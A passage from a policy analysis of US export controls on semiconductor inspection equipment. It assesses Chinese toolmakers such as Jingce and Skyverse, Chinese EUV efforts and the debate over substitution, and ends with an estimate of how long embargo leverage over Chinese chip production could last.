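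Export controls on components hurt Chinese toolmakers more than controls on finished tools do. CSIS points out that the rules of October 2022 and later cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expert help that they had been able to buy legally. Jingce says its supply of core parts has become more complete and stable, so the restrictions haven't stopped it. But its 14 nm inspection tools arrived well after its 7 nm film tools, and limited access to components may be part of the reason.

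### Chinese EUV scanners and mask inspection

In 2015 Chinese planners set targets of making immersion DUV scanners domestically before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030, according to CSIS. They missed the immersion target. In October 2025 the House committee wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable scanner of either kind. Chiu expected leading Chinese chipmakers to receive a domestic immersion scanner late in 2026, but did not expect it to be ready for production. @lithos_graphein thinks that Chinese immersion scanners will not match the ones blocked by export controls even by 2030.

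China has nevertheless made some progress on EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Precision optics were a major obstacle. Huawei is probably also involved. CSIS mentions a 2022 Huawei patent application for EUV lithography and a Dutch newspaper's report that an ASML employee who stole trade secrets later worked for Huawei.

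A machine that can produce EUV light may still be years away from mass-producing chips. ASML shipped its first EUV production system in 2013, but products with EUV chips didn't reach the market until 2019. If a Chinese prototype prints a working chip in 2028, it could easily take until the early 2030s to become useful in a factory. Chinese engineers may need less time than ASML did because they already know that the approach works.

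No Chinese company appears to sell an actinic mask inspection tool, though China's EUV scanner project would solve many of the same problems. In 2025 a group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, reported an EUV source driven by a solid-state laser that turned 3.4% of the laser's energy into usable light. An inspection tool needs much less total light than a scanner, so such a source might be useful for inspecting masks before it could run a scanner. That is only a guess, and Lasertec's 18 years of work on inspection tools suggests that the mirrors and software would take much longer to develop than the light source.

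### Do export controls speed up substitution?

According to CSIS, critics of controls argue that sales to China pay for the research that keeps American toolmakers ahead, and that a ban sends that money to Chinese rivals instead.

CSIS argues that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the United States restricted it. A 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes before 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm before 2025. The modern American controls began with the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. CSIS adds that China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment that makes them, with no American controls in place. It quotes Bernstein's finding that a sector's technical and market complexity predicts Chinese progress better than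 export controls do.

This shows fairly convincingly that the Chinese government would have funded toolmakers anyway. It is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese chipmakers would have bought the tools. A chipmaker that can order from KLA has little reason to let a new supplier experiment on its production line. According to a press report that CSIS cites, YMTC assigned more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers to removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant controls applied to YMTC. CSIS treats this as a response to fear of future controls. But the United States had cut off Fujian Jinhua only months earlier, so the fear came from a control on another company. Caixin Global reports that YMTC now quickly tests domestic prototypes for its production lines.

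Export controls also made it harder to develop Chinese tools. CSIS found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly since 2021. It suggests that the slowdown may be due to the loss of foreign parts and expertise, or to lower demand for Chinese tools as buyers stockpiled foreign ones. The House committee says Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can usefully spend. Jingce's long order backlog supports this, because more orders wouldn't shorten it.

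The argument that losing Chinese sales would hurt American research is weak for KLA at the moment. Without its Chinese customers, who provide less than 30% of its revenue, KLA would still bring in about $11.6 billion a year at its September 2026 rate, close to its total revenue in the year to June 2025. It could therefore afford to keep up its research, which costs well over $1 billion a year. Skyverse spent about $90 million on research. The argument would be stronger if spending on AI chips fell sharply and other customers bought less.

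CSIS's analogy to selling China nuclear submarines fits inspection tools poorly. CSIS argues that China would copy the submarines and keep funding its own, so the revenue would be a bad bargain. But nobody proposes to sell submarines, while KLA already sells most of its products to ordinary Chinese factories, and those sales keep business away from Skyverse. @lithos_graphein argues that this can shut out a competitor for good. He points out that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced factories, and he thinks continued sales of some ASML scanners would keep out Chinese ones too.

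Export controls have probably sped up substitution on the advanced lines they cover, where SMIC and others have few alternatives. Without the controls, Chinese policy would still have produced inspection companies, but most likely fewer customers would have been willing to try their tools. The effect on ordinary factories is smaller because KLA can still sell to them. A country-wide control would block those sales. Skyverse and Jingce together would need about seven times their current sales to replace KLA's new equipment, and would gain revenue and experience by doing so.

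### How long the leverage could last

The estimate that follows assumes that all the supplier countries refuse to sell or service advanced optical inspection tools, starting now. It covers wafer inspection at SMIC's kind of 7 nm line. Three quantities matter:

- **Stockpile (K):** how long China can use tools and parts that it bought earlier and has not yet installed.
- **Decline (D):** how long installed tools keep working well enough after those reserves are gone.
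- **Substitutes (S):** how long Chinese companies need to get adequate tools accepted and build them in quantity.

New production lines need new tools, so leverage over expansion starts when a factory's spare tools run out, after K years (zero if it has none). It ends when substitutes arrive, after S years, so it lasts S − K years. Leverage over existing output starts only when installed tools fail, D years after the spares run out, so it lasts S − K − D years. If that number is negative, there is no leverage over existing output.

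The stockpile would probably last about a year, and a range of half a year to two years seems reasonable. In the two years to June 2025, KLA's Chinese customers spent about $2.4 billion more than they would have at the previous year's rate. If that rate was normal demand, the extra spending bought ten months' supply. Some of those tools went straight into new factories. But according to CSIS, the chief executives of ASML and of the Dutch deposition toolmaker ASM said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were still struggling to absorb what they had bought. A Lam executive described similar stocking of inventory. The tools would last longer if the government directed them to SMIC, which needs only part of the national stock.

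How quickly unsupported tools would decline is harder to estimate. Restricted factories have kept their tools running for four years, but a ban on all service in China would be harsher, so this report uses a range of 1.5 to 4 years after the reserves run out.

The estimate of how long substitutes will take starts from Jingce's 14 nm bright-field tools, whose acceptance might take another half a year to a year. Developing and delivering a 7 nm tool might then take one to three years, and acceptance another half a year to a year. Building enough of them might take one to three more years, for a total of three to eight years.

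| Years | Least leverage | Middle | Most leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile lasts (K) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Installed tools last after that (D) | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Substitutes arrive (S) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Leverage over expansion (S − K) | 1 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Leverage over existing output (S − K − D) | None | 1 | 6 |

The outer columns each combine three extreme assumptions, so the truth is probably nearer the middle. Leverage would also fade gradually, because a factory with failing tools would inspect less before it stopped production, and a mediocre Chinese tool would help before a good one arrived. Customers have already accepted Jingce's tools at 7 nm for measuring films and shapes and for electron-beam defect review. For these uses, S may be only a year or two, which would leave little leverage over expansion and none over existing output.

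The middle case also depends on whether the embargo itself speeds up substitution, which is disputed. If it helped Chinese toolmakers finish a year sooner, leverage over expansion would last three years instead of four, and leverage over existing output would disappear.
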